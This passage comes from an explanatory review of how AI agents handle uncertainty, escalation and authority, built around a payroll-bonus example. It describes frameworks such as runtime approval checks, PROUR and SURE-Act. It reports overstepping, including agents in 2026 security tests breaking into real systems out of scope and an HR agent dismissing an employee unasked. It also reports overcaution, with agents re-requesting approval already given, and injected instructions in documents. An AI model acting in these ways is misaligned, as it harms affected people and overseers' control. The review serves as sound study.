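| 98% each, no repairs, and all failures fall in the same runs | 98% |
| 98% each, no repairs, and no run has more than one failure | 60% |

The last two rows show the extremes. If one misunderstanding ruins every step, all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs and the other 98% succeed. If no two failures occur in the same run, they spoil 20 × 2%, or 40%, of runs. In both cases, the agent's estimate of its chance of failure at each step could be exactly right.

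For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the steps, which is positive if they tend to succeed or fail together and zero if they are independent. Multiplying the two rates leaves out the second term. When Lin and colleagues measured this in the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the correlation was positive for both models they tested, and multiplying the true step rates underestimated success on tasks longer than a few steps. An agent that multiplied accurate step estimates would therefore escalate too often. Overconfidence has the opposite effect, and in the table, a three-point error at each step lowers the true chance of success from 67% to 36%.

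For a longer task, the calculation is exact if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

P(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

This holds however the steps depend on one another, as long as a failed step cannot be repaired. But the agent may not know whether the earlier steps succeeded. Mao's *Thesis Proposal* (2026), a plan for research on agents' confidence, describes how a confident mistake can produce a misleading tool result, which makes the next step look more certain than it is. Suppose the payroll agent enters 10 days of unpaid leave for Sarah when the record shows 20. The payroll calculator accepts the number and returns a plausible bonus, and every later step is a routine operation on the wrong amount. The agent could report high confidence in each of those steps and still pay Sarah too much.

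### Whether confidence measures for single answers still work

Most confidence measures come from research on single answers, and they can become unreliable even in ordinary conversation. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports that models were about as accurate in a dialogue as when given the same information in a single summary, but that their confidence signals differed greatly between the two.

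Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well such measures carry over to agents. They ran five models on 478 tasks from the three areas of τ²-bench (retail, airline and telecom) and BFCL-v4, another tool-use benchmark. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the words of its actions, the model's own assessment of the finished run, and the agreement between that run and three repeats of the same task.

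They scored each measure by how often it gave a successful run higher confidence than a failed one, with 50% again equivalent to guessing. When the best version of each measure was picked for each model and dataset, the average scores were 63% for word probabilities, 69% for self-assessment and 71% for agreement between the actions in repeated runs. These averages are higher than someone using an agent on new tasks could expect, because they wouldn't know in advance which version would work best.

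Word probabilities were the least dependable. They give one number per step, so developers must decide how to combine them. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, one measure scored about 73% when averaged over the steps and 23% when taken from the first step alone. A score of 23% means the failed runs usually had higher confidence than the successful ones. Of the 240 combinations Bouchard and Chauhan tried, 91 scored below 50%. Many of those scores could be noise, but for 21 the whole confidence interval was below 50%.

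Self-assessment needs only one extra call to the model. It did well on BFCL-v4, where one version scored between 75% and 85% for every model, but the same version scored between 23% and 66% on the airline tasks. The individual airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks, but a developer could not safely assume that a result from one area would hold in another.

Agreement between repeated runs often worked best, but it is awkward to measure when the agent's actions have side effects. A payroll agent cannot pay Sarah four times to see whether the runs agree, so it would need to do the runs on a realistic copy of the payroll system. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried resampling only the next action while keeping the conversation fixed, which avoids side effects. With GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, this scored at most 59%. Agreement can also mislead when the agent keeps failing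 in the same way. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and a measure based on whether repeated runs reached the same outcome scored 34%.

Measures built for single answers can therefore be somewhat informative about a long task, but developers must retest them for each model and type of task. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only finished runs, so their results do not show whether stopping an agent on a low score would prevent any failures.

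### What the agent should ask for

A clearer request will not help an agent that lacks the ability to do the task. Even if the department head confirms that Sarah's bonus should be pro rata, the agent may still handle her unpaid leave incorrectly. It needs a person or system that can do the calculation or check it.

When a tool is missing, the agent should name the step it cannot carry out and ask for the tool or for a person to do that step. For example, an agent that cannot amend a tax return can still prepare the figures for whoever will.

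When the agent's skill is in doubt, it can ask for a stronger solver, such as a more capable model or dedicated payroll software. It should have some evidence that the other solver does better on similar cases. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for that evidence. Before starting the software tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed 87% of the time on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

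The agent can also ask for a smaller task. The payroll officer could work out the leave adjustment and let the agent do the rest. Shorter stretches of work are less likely to fail. If each step independently has a 98% chance of success, five steps will all succeed about 90% of the time, and twenty steps about 67%. A person who checks the work after every five steps can also correct an error before it affects later steps.

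Or the agent can do the whole calculation and ask the officer to review it before the payment goes out. It should then send its draft, point out how it treated the unpaid leave, and give its record on similar cases. The record matters because the agent's confidence could lead it to skip the review. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches every error, and a wrong bonus costs $500 to correct. The review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 4% ($20/$500). With 47 of 50 past bonuses correct, the estimated chance is 6%, so the agent should ask. If it relied instead on feeling 99% sure, it would put the expected cost of an error at $5, less than the $20 review, and would pay Sarah without asking.

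## Unclear permissions

The payroll agent may know the tax rule and which Sarah the user means, have checked that the bonus is unpaid, and have calculated the amount correctly, but still lack the authority to pay her. Better records or more skill won't give it that authority, which has to come from someone entitled to grant it, and that person may not have decided yet.

### Whose permission counts

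Up to three parties may have a say in one action: the user, who requests it; the operator, which is the company or developer that deployed the agent and set its limits; and the owner, who controls the affected system. In the simplest payroll case, the company is both operator and owner. But suppose Sarah works for a subsidiary that runs its own payroll. The user can request the bonus, and the operator may have set up the agent to pay bonuses, but the subsidiary's finance manager decides who may make payments from its accounts. Approval from one party cannot replace missing approval from another.

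AI developers' published rules deal mainly with users and operators. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, the application developer's, the user's, and finally default guidelines that context can override. If the developer has limited the payroll agent to bonuses of $2,000, a user cannot raise the limit by asking. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, a summary of the document that guides the company's Claude models, names three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users.

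Neither list includes the owner of an affected system, unless the owner is also the operator or the user. OpenAI tells its models to favour actions that cause little disruption to non-users, but such actions can still need the owner's consent.

An agent may also read that somebody has approved an action. Under OpenAI's ranking, tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. An email with the line "The finance director has approved this" is therefore only a report of an approval, and anyone could have written it. An entry in the company's approval system is better evidence if the operator has told the agent to rely on that system. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 clarification that allows for such cases by letting models sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

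Permission to follow a document may not cover everything in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to carry out the security instructions on a company wiki page. The page includes orders to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user authorised the agent to follow the page, but probably didn't know it contained those orders. OpenAI wants the model to point them out and ask before changing anything.

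### Forbidden actions and unclear ones

Suppose a company rule bars employees from approving their own bonuses, and a user asks the agent to pay her a bonus that only she has approved. The rule clearly forbids this, so the agent should decline and explain why. Asking her to confirm would wrongly suggest that her answer could make the payment acceptable.

Suppose department heads may approve bonuses costing up to $2,000, and Sarah's bonus is $1,900. The employer also owes about $145 in payroll tax on it, which brings the cost to $2,045. If the rule doesn't specify whether the limit includes this tax, the agent can't tell whether the department head can authorise the payment. The agent can prepare the payment but should ask the finance director before sending it. The answer may also apply to similar cases later.

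An agent needs to distinguish forbidden actions from unclear ones. If it treats a forbidden action as unclear, people may argue it into acting, and if it treats every unclear action as forbidden, it blocks legitimate work. Developers can reduce the number of unclear cases by deciding in advance whether an action is allowed when the instructions don't mention it. OpenAI prohibits certain high-risk activities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise them, so an agent without that authorisation can treat them as forbidden. Similarly, a company could require a recorded approval for any bonus above a certain amount.

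In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into real organisations' systems outside the scope of the tests. The organisations had not agreed to an attack, so the agents clearly lacked permission. An agent that mistook a real system for part of the simulation had misjudged the state of its environment, and one that recognised the system as real was doing something forbidden. A clearer rule about permission would not correct the first mistake. OpenAI's rules address it by requiring models to act as though their actions have real effects, even in what looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise.

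### Why access to a tool is not permission

Many computer systems check who someone is at login and then grant a fixed set of rights. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a review of agent security research, that this approach suits software that follows predictable code but not agents, whose behaviour depends on the text they read as they work. For example, the rights that let an agent summarise meeting notes in a user's email would also let it collect password-reset links.

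They also offer a proof that no advance check can be perfect. For any program and input, an agent could be told to run the program on that input and perform a forbidden deletion if the program ever finishes. A checker that could always tell whether an agent would break its permissions could then tell whether any program would finish. This is the halting problem, which is unsolvable in general.

The proof applies to predictions about every possible agent. A system can still refuse the deletion when an agent attempts it, since this only requires comparing one action with a rule. The proof is therefore a reason to check permissions when an agent acts. But as Shi and colleagues also point out, these checks may miss a step that looks harmless but prepares the way for a harmful one.

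They propose deciding when to involve a person with a ratio:

safety margin = (trust in the agent's beliefs × trust in its intention) / risk of the action

The agent acts alone when the margin is above an upper threshold. The system pauses and asks the user to confirm when the margin is between the two thresholds, and blocks the action when it is below the lower one. For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, the risk of a payment is 0.5, and both trust scores are 0.9. The margin is (0.9 × 0.9)/0.5, or 1.62, so the agent pays. If the bonus amount came from an unverified email and trust in the agent's beliefs fell to 0.6, the margin would be 1.08 and the system would ask the user. If that trust fell to 0.4, the margin would be 0.72 and the system would block the payment.

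This is a reasonable way to respond to unreliable information, but it does not measure authority. An agent with perfect records and a sound plan could score well above 1.5 even if nobody had approved the bonus. In the middle range, the agent asks the user, who may not have the authority to approve it. The agent would still need to check separately that the right person had approved the payment.

### The Informed Abstention Framework

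*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a framework that includes a check for approval, to counter what it calls compliance bias, the incentive for agents to proceed when they lack the information or authorisation to do so safely. One source of this incentive is how benchmarks score agents. The paper cites an observation by Kapoor and colleagues (2025) that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. It also cites a failure that Microsoft's AI Red Team described, in which a human resources agent dismissed an employee when the user had only asked for advice on managing poor performance.

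In the framework, three kinds of gap make the agent pause before its next tool call, name what is missing and try to get it.

| Gap | Trigger | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agent lacks a value that the tool requires | Ask for that value by name |
| Verification | The agent cannot confirm the current state, or whether its last action worked | Make one limited check, then hand off to a person if the doubt remains |
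| Authority | The action is a binding commitment or high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved | State the exact action and its consequences, and ask for approval |

Specification gaps cover the missing parameters and some of the ambiguity in unclear requests. Verification gaps cover uncertainty about state, and authority gaps cover part of the uncertainty about permissions. The framework has no category for missing factual knowledge or for doubt about the agent's ability.

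Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put it into practice by writing a program that sits between the agent and its tools. They illustrate the program's three checks with the request "Give Sarah a $500 bonus".

The constraint check compares the agent's tool call with a list of required fields. The simulated company has two employees called Sarah, and the user has given no reason for the bonus. The program therefore rejects the call and returns an error that lists the employee ID and the reason as missing.

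Once the agent has both, the commitment check uses a second language model, the guard, to read the conversation and decide whether the user has explicitly approved the payment. If the guard finds no approval, the program blocks the call. The guard does not see the agent's reasoning or instructions, so the same trick is less likely to mislead both models.

The grounding check reads the system's state up to five times, half a second apart. In the bonus example, it looks for a new entry in the company's ledger and issues a warning if none appears. Because it runs after the payment, it can stop the agent from reporting a failed payment as successful, but it cannot prevent a duplicate.

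The checks run outside the agent because text in a conversation can cause a model to ignore its instructions but cannot switch off a separate program that tests every call for an employee ID. The commitment check offers weaker protection because its guard is also a language model reading text. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend showing the guard only the user's message, but in their test it read the full conversation, so misleading text was more likely to reach it.

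The operator, not the agent, decides which actions count as high impact by listing, for each tool, the required fields, whether a call needs confirmation, and which parts of the system's state to check afterwards. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give three reasons for this: a model may misjudge how sensitive an action is, someone may persuade it that a risky action is routine, and the rule is often a legal or business decision. For example, a company might require approval for bonuses above $2,000 because of an agreement with its auditors, and the agent could not infer this from the user's request.

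Someone has to write and maintain the list. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team could do this fairly quickly for a fixed set of payroll tools. With hundreds of tools, the work would need experts in each area and people with the authority to set policy.

### What the test of the framework showed

The test used 144 simulated scenarios in human resources and server management. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, something was missing and the agent was supposed to hold back or give a warning. In the 24 safe controls, the user had already given explicit approval and the agent was supposed to act. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent blocked, paused or warned. The usability rate is the share of safe controls in which it completed the task without asking again.

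Each of seven models ran under three conditions: no abstention policy, a prompt that asked for caution, and the runtime checks. Each table cell gives the safety rate followed by the usability rate.

| Model | No policy | Prompt only | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
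| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

With the runtime checks, safety ranged from 87.5% to 91% and usability from 75% to 92%. The prompt alone made every model safer, but GPT-4o's usability fell from 79.2% (19 of the 24 approved actions) to 4.2% (one action). Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that the worst-affected models kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same prompt made both Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini more usable. An operator therefore cannot predict how a cautious prompt will affect a particular model without testing it. This fits Moon's earlier finding that a single line of wording could greatly change abstention rates.

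The safety gain from the runtime checks is more convincing than the usability gain because it appeared in all seven models. The usability gain is harder to interpret because only the runtime condition's prompt had a line instructing the agent to go ahead without asking again if the user had already approved the action. That line may account for much of GPT-4o's recovery. Llama's usability was lower with the runtime checks than with the prompt alone. The condition without a policy was not neutral either, since its prompt included the instruction "Do not delay."

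The usability figures also come from only 24 safe controls, so one scenario moves the rate by 4.2 percentage points. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a model that completed 22 of the 24 would run from about 73% to 99%. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios are related. A language model wrote five variations of each of 24 handwritten originals. If each original accounts for six scenarios, counting itself, the 24 safe controls came from only four originals.

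The published counts of hazardous scenarios do not add up either. The 36 specification gaps, 54 authority gaps and 24 verification gaps total 114 instead of 120. The other six may be variations of a scenario in which a request to restart a server contains a malicious command, since that scenario fits none of the three categories.

The runtime condition missed 9–12.5% of hazardous scenarios. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute these misses to the agent declining without calling a tool, so the checks never ran. If they are right, the agent took no hazardous action in those cases, and the miss rate does not measure how often an unauthorised action went through. They also say operators can adjust the balance between safety and usability by changing how strict the guard is, but they tested only one guard setting.

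For permission, the main limitation is that the commitment check establishes whether the user has confirmed an action, but not whether the user was entitled to approve it. In one hazardous scenario, a user with standard access rights asks for a $5,000 bonus for Sarah Smith, and the agent should block the payment because it lacks explicit authorisation. In a safe control, the agent asks the user to confirm a $1,000 bonus, the user says yes, and the agent should pay. A department head with no authority over bonuses could therefore pass the check by typing "confirmed". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that in some fields, such as law, the person whose approval counts may not be the user.

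### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent and its user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which defines the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable (such as spending money or using private data), and when it must pause. A product's design can set the scope in advance, or the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit to complete the reservations. Once the user agrees, it can make the bookings without asking about each one. A payroll officer could similarly authorise an agent to pay ten named employees up to $2,000 each by Friday evening.

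The agent must stay within its scope unless it asks for and receives a wider one, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. Each scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the allowed tools, the deadline and the maximum cost.

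When the user's preferences remain unclear, the rules leave more to the model's judgment. It should make assumptions that are acceptable under every plausible reading and avoid "significant unapproved risks". When asked to delete old promotional emails, for example, it might offer to archive them so the user can recover them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes a model that fills in details while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Under Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's framework, by contrast, the operator specifies in advance which actions need approval. Relying on the model's judgment avoids having to list every case, but the model may underestimate a risk the operator would have listed.

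OpenAI introduced its rules on scope in September 2025. The release notes for its December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no changes to these rules, though both updates included unspecified minor edits.

Anthropic relies less on rules. According to its summary, the constitution is mostly explanations and guidance, including heuristics for weighing helpfulness to Anthropic, operators and users against other values. This may help a model in situations that no rule covers, but it gives an operator less to verify than a maximum cost or a deadline does.

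Neither document can guarantee that a particular payment will wait for approval. OpenAI cautions that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. An operator that wants no bonus above $2,000 paid without the finance director's approval needs the payment system to enforce that rule.

### Approval fatigue and repeated confirmation

OpenAI warns that a scope that makes users repeatedly confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. The record would then show that a person had approved each action, although nobody had considered whether it was right.

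An officer can catch more errors when an agent asks for approval less often. In a hypothetical example, a payroll agent makes 200 payments a month, and 10 of them are wrong. If it asks an officer to approve all 200 and the officer reads only 30% of the requests carefully, the officer will catch about three errors. If it asks only about the 40 largest or most unusual payments, which include eight of the errors, and the officer reads 90% of those requests carefully, the officer will catch about seven. This improvement depends on the company's policy selecting most of the wrong payments for review. If the 40 payments had included only three of the errors, the officer would have caught slightly fewer than when asked about all 200.

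Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian answer the objection similarly. They cite Natali and colleagues (2025), who argue that interruptions at moments of real uncertainty work better than either full automation or full manual control. They also want each request to name the specific action and its key details, because a person can learn little from a vague "Are you sure?". Their test used simulated conversations, so it doesn't show whether people keep reading such requests after months of use. An operator could check its own records for signs of fatigue, such as an officer who approves every request within two seconds.

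A related complaint is that agents ask again after someone has said yes, as GPT-4o did under the cautious prompt. Telling the agent to accept earlier approvals can solve this, but the agent may then apply an approval too broadly. In the test, the guard looked for approval anywhere in the conversation. If the user approves $1,000 for Sarah and the agent later recalculates the bonus as $1,500, a guard could accept the old approval for the new amount. A program can avoid this by recording the recipient, amount and expiry date with each approval, and asking again only if the payment no longer matches.

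Another objection is that formal approval doesn't match how many organisations work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that people may approve things verbally, share the decision among several colleagues or sign off only afterwards. An agent that demands explicit approval would block payments that everyone involved considers settled. If the finance director has agreed to Sarah's bonus by phone, the payroll officer can record this in the approval system, and the agent can pay. If the company normally signs off on bonuses after paying them, the finance director can make that a written rule with a maximum amount, so the agent doesn't have to infer permission from past payments.

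## Choosing between acting, checking, asking and handing over

An agent that notices it is uncertain can still respond wrongly. Li and colleagues give two examples from airline bookings. In the first, the agent asks the customer for a preference that only the customer knows, but also asks for a ticket number that one of its tools could have returned. Asking for the number wastes a turn, and the task stalls. In the second, the customer wants a later flight. The agent looks up the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and makes the wrong booking.

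Recent agents both ask unnecessary questions and fail to ask necessary ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, recorded 609 questions across all its models. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement at all. When users left out requirements in information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question more than 5% of the time (23.0% and 11.8%). *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from the user's history and details that only the user can supply. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the latter.

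Making these agents ask more often would not be enough, because many of their questions were already the wrong ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) calls the skill they lack "selective escalation", which means recognising during a task that they cannot fill a gap through exploration or inference and need someone with more information to fill it.

### Where the missing information is

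Li and colleagues studied past runs on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5.5 labelled what the agent was unsure of at each decision, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. This gave them 19,022 uncertain decisions.

| What was uncertain | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Which customer, order or booking was involved | 6,438 |
| The current state of a record | 3,880 |
| Whether the details in a tool call were right | 2,356 |
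| What the user wanted | 2,075 |
| Whether a calculation was right | 1,751 |
| Whether the agent had completed every part of the task | 1,281 |
| Something the agent asked the user but could have looked up | 645 |
| What the company's policy allowed | 596 |

Li and colleagues classify only 2,075 decisions (10.9%) as user-side, meaning they were about what the user wanted. They classify the other 89.1% as decisions about the world, which tools, policy documents or calculation could resolve.

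That figure probably overstates how much a lookup can settle. In one of the calculation cases, the agent arrived at $255 when the tool results gave $305, which looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of evidence. Counting the calculation cases separately would reduce the share attributed to uncertainty about the world to 80%. The count also gives every decision the same weight, although one misunderstanding about which flight to book may do more harm than ten skipped lookups. Still, the imbalance is large enough to show that an agent that can only resolve uncertainty by asking the user will often ask the wrong source.

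### How PROUR chooses a response

Li and colleagues' system, PROUR ("proactive uncertainty routing"), tries to work out where the missing information is before the agent seeks it. It follows four steps at each decision.

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes five independent guesses at the user's goal.
2. For each of these readings, the model proposes four possible next actions. An action is either a tool call with all its details or a reply to the user. The system discards malformed actions, removes duplicates and pools the rest.
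3. The model scores every action in the pool under every reading. This gives a probability distribution p_k(a) for each reading k.
4. The system averages the K distributions (here K = 5) into a single one, p̄(a).

The total uncertainty about the next action is the entropy of that average, where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a). PROUR splits it with the formula from the first section, using readings of the goal in place of models:

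H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The part in square brackets measures how much the distribution over actions varies between readings. It is zero if every reading leads to the same distribution. The last term is the average entropy within a reading, which is the doubt that would remain if the agent knew what the user wanted. Kirchhof and colleagues' objections to the terms aleatoric and epistemic apply more to the names of these two parts than to the method.

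PROUR asks the user if the disagreement between readings is above 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the world if the average entropy within a reading is above 0.20. If neither threshold is exceeded, the agent acts. PROUR considers asking the user first because the right thing to look up may depend on which reading is correct.

A small second model then writes the question. Questions about the world go to a verifier, a language model with read-only tools. The verifier must support its answer with a tool result, a calculation or a passage of policy, or else reply "insufficient evidence". Li and colleagues trained the question writer with the information-gain reward described earlier, except that for questions to the verifier, the reward increases with how much the question raises the probability of the correct next action.

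Measuring disagreement over actions, rather than how ambiguous the request is, can avoid unnecessary questions. In the earlier example where both Sarahs' bonuses were in one batch, the two readings lead to the same action, so the disagreement is zero and PROUR gives the agent no reason to ask which Sarah the user means.

### Four cases in bits

A simplified version with two equally likely readings and two possible actions shows what the formula can detect. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between the two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain action has an entropy of 0.

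Suppose the agent is certain to pay Sarah in sales under the first reading and Sarah in legal under the second. Averaging the two distributions gives an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy within each reading is 0. The disagreement is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and PROUR asks the user.

Now suppose the agent knows which Sarah is meant but not whether her bonus has gone out, so under both readings it is evenly split between paying and holding back. The average is again an even split. The entropy within each reading is 1 bit, so the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0, and PROUR checks the world.

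| Situation | Disagreement between readings | Average entropy within a reading | PROUR's response | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading means a different Sarah | 1 | 0 | Ask the user | Asking the user |
| The bonus may already have gone out | 0 | 1 | Check the world | Reading the ledger |
| The agent has all the records but is split between two pro rata amounts | 0 | 1 | Check the world | A better solver or a reviewer |
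| The agent is certain it should pay, but nobody has approved the bonus | 0 | 0 | Act | Approval from the finance director |

The first two rows follow Li and colleagues' explanation of the two terms. The last two, which they do not discuss, are an added test of the formula.

In the third row, the agent is unsure because it calculates badly. The numbers are identical to those in the second row, so no choice of thresholds could separate the two cases. PROUR's verifier can redo a calculation, but in the main experiments it was the same 8-billion-parameter model as the agent and would probably have the same weakness. However, if the verifier has returned every relevant record and the agent is still split between the same two amounts, its uncertainty probably comes from a lack of ability, and another lookup is unlikely to help. An agent that calculates badly but confidently would not show this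 sign, because its entropy would be close to zero.

The fourth row is more serious because the agent would make the payment. PROUR treats a confirmation that policy requires as an ordinary action. The result is "act" whether the model puts all its probability on sending the approval request or omits that step and puts it all on paying. Both terms are zero in either case, so they cannot show whether an approval is missing. An operator needs a separate authority check, such as the runtime checks described earlier.

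The thresholds also don't depend on the stakes. When the agent was only preparing a draft for the user to read, guessing between the two Sarahs was better than asking, but PROUR would ask. PROUR can also pay when it should ask. If there is a 5% chance that the user means the other Sarah, and the model samples readings at that rate, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples will be her (0.95 to the power of 5). PROUR would then usually pay without asking, although with the earlier figures asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above 0.33%.

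### What routing added

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They trained only the question writer, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and only on retail tasks. The table gives average success over three runs. In the three variants of PROUR, they changed only how the system chooses its response.

| Method | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
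|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan (best earlier method) | 23.19% | 24.00% | 23.60% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, asking only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, checking only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, with a prompt choosing the response | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.3 |

PROUR's average success rate was 4.57 percentage points higher than Ask-before-Plan's, and it took fewer steps. The entropy formula accounts for only part of that gain. A plain prompt that told the model to choose between acting, asking and checking came within 2.4 points of PROUR, a difference of about four retail tasks and less than one airline task. Training the question writer mattered more than the formula. With the formula and an untrained question writer of the same size, average success was only 22.51%.

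The variants also show why a fixed response is risky. An agent that could only check did slightly worse on retail tasks than one with no intervention, but it did best on airline tasks, beating the full system by less than one task. A developer who tested only one of these areas could have drawn the wrong conclusion about checking.

On 240 airline decisions with corrected labels, PROUR chose among the three responses much better than the prompt did, with an average F1 of 0.74 against 0.54. Task success improved far less, perhaps because a small agent fails for many other reasons even when it has the right information. Success also rose with a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 37.12% to 48.20%. On τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark with telecom tasks added, PROUR averaged 29.00% with the original small agent, compared with 27.23% for the best earlier method.

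Developers cannot copy the thresholds from one model to another. When Li and colleagues calibrated a different model, GLM-4-32B, they got thresholds of 0.20 and 0.08 instead of 0.25 and 0.20, and using these values raised its success rate from 33.26% to 37.00%. Matsnev found a similar problem with uncertainty that models state in words. When the threshold for asking rose from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 caught 4% of incomplete household requests, down from 48%, while DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 on the same tasks rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

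The method also takes a lot of computation. Each decision requires 30 model calls: five for the readings, 20 for the proposed actions and five for the scoring. Limiting PROUR to 16 uncertainty estimates per task cut the average time from 697 to 559 seconds, and the success rate was no lower (29.42% with the limit, 28.17% without). Li and colleagues suggest that later interventions mostly add redundant evidence.

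PROUR has no way to hand a task to anyone other than the user. When the verifier returns "insufficient evidence", PROUR adds that result to the agent's history and continues the run. In the experiments, a language model that knew the full goal simulated the user, so the results don't show what happens when the user has no answer.

### Learning from the actions an agent did not take

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control computers and robots, treats the choice between acting, observing and asking as an open problem, partly because the answer depends on whether the action can be undone. Liu and colleagues built their system, SURE-Act, around the consequences of each choice. It uses the utility formula from the first section, which is the chance of success minus weighted penalties for interaction cost and for critical errors (unauthorised irreversible actions).

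Those quantities are hard to learn because the log of a completed task shows only what followed from the action the agent took. Liu and colleagues solved this with ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tool-use tasks in which they could save and copy the state of the environment. At 1,036 decision points, they made a copy for each kind of move available: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to make that move for one turn, then let it finish the task as usual. This produced 3,115 outcomes.

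They used these to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the controller, to predict success, cost and critical errors for each kind of move. Because the choice depends on which move is better and not on the exact scores, they added a penalty for ranking errors. If move a did better than move b by an observed gap g, and the controller predicts utilities Q̂_a and Q̂_b, the penalty is

max(0, g − (Q̂_a − Q̂_b))

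If asking turned out 0.3 better than acting but the controller predicted a difference of only 0.1, the penalty would be 0.2. In a test on recorded outcomes, adding this penalty raised the average utility of the controller's choices by 0.031. When the system runs, the controller picks the kind of move with the highest predicted utility, and the agent writes the question or tool call.

The weights determine how cautious the system is. Liu and colleagues set both to 1. Suppose paying Sarah now has a 90% chance of completing the task and a 5% chance of being an unauthorised payment. Asking first removes that risk but adds an interaction cost of 0.1. Paying scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and asking scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the agent pays. Asking scores higher only if the weight on critical errors is above 2. A company that regards one unauthorised payment as worse than two failed tasks would therefore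 need a higher weight than the experiments used.

### Gains and limits of SURE-Act

When the controller stayed in charge for the whole task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions and lowered the benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.071. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule under which the agent finishes the task alone once the controller has proposed the same kind of move three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decisions, and the score rose above that of the unaided agent.

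| Agent size and tasks | Change in score | 95% interval, allowing for related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, task families used in development | +0.0344 | −0.019 to 0.080 |
| 8 billion, new task families | +0.0216 | −0.021 to 0.066 |
| 4 billion, new task families | +0.0575 | −0.006 to 0.130 |
| 14 billion, new task families | +0.0252 | Not reported |

The three reported intervals all include zero, so the gains might disappear on other kinds of task. However, SURE-Act clearly outperformed two rules adapted from earlier systems, including SAGE-Agent, by 0.151 and 0.144. Those rules overrode the agent at every decision and mostly asked questions, which suggests that they did worse largely because they constantly interrupted. Critical errors were also more common with SURE-Act in all three evaluations for which Liu and colleagues give figures, so they describe the gain as one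 in task competence, not safety.

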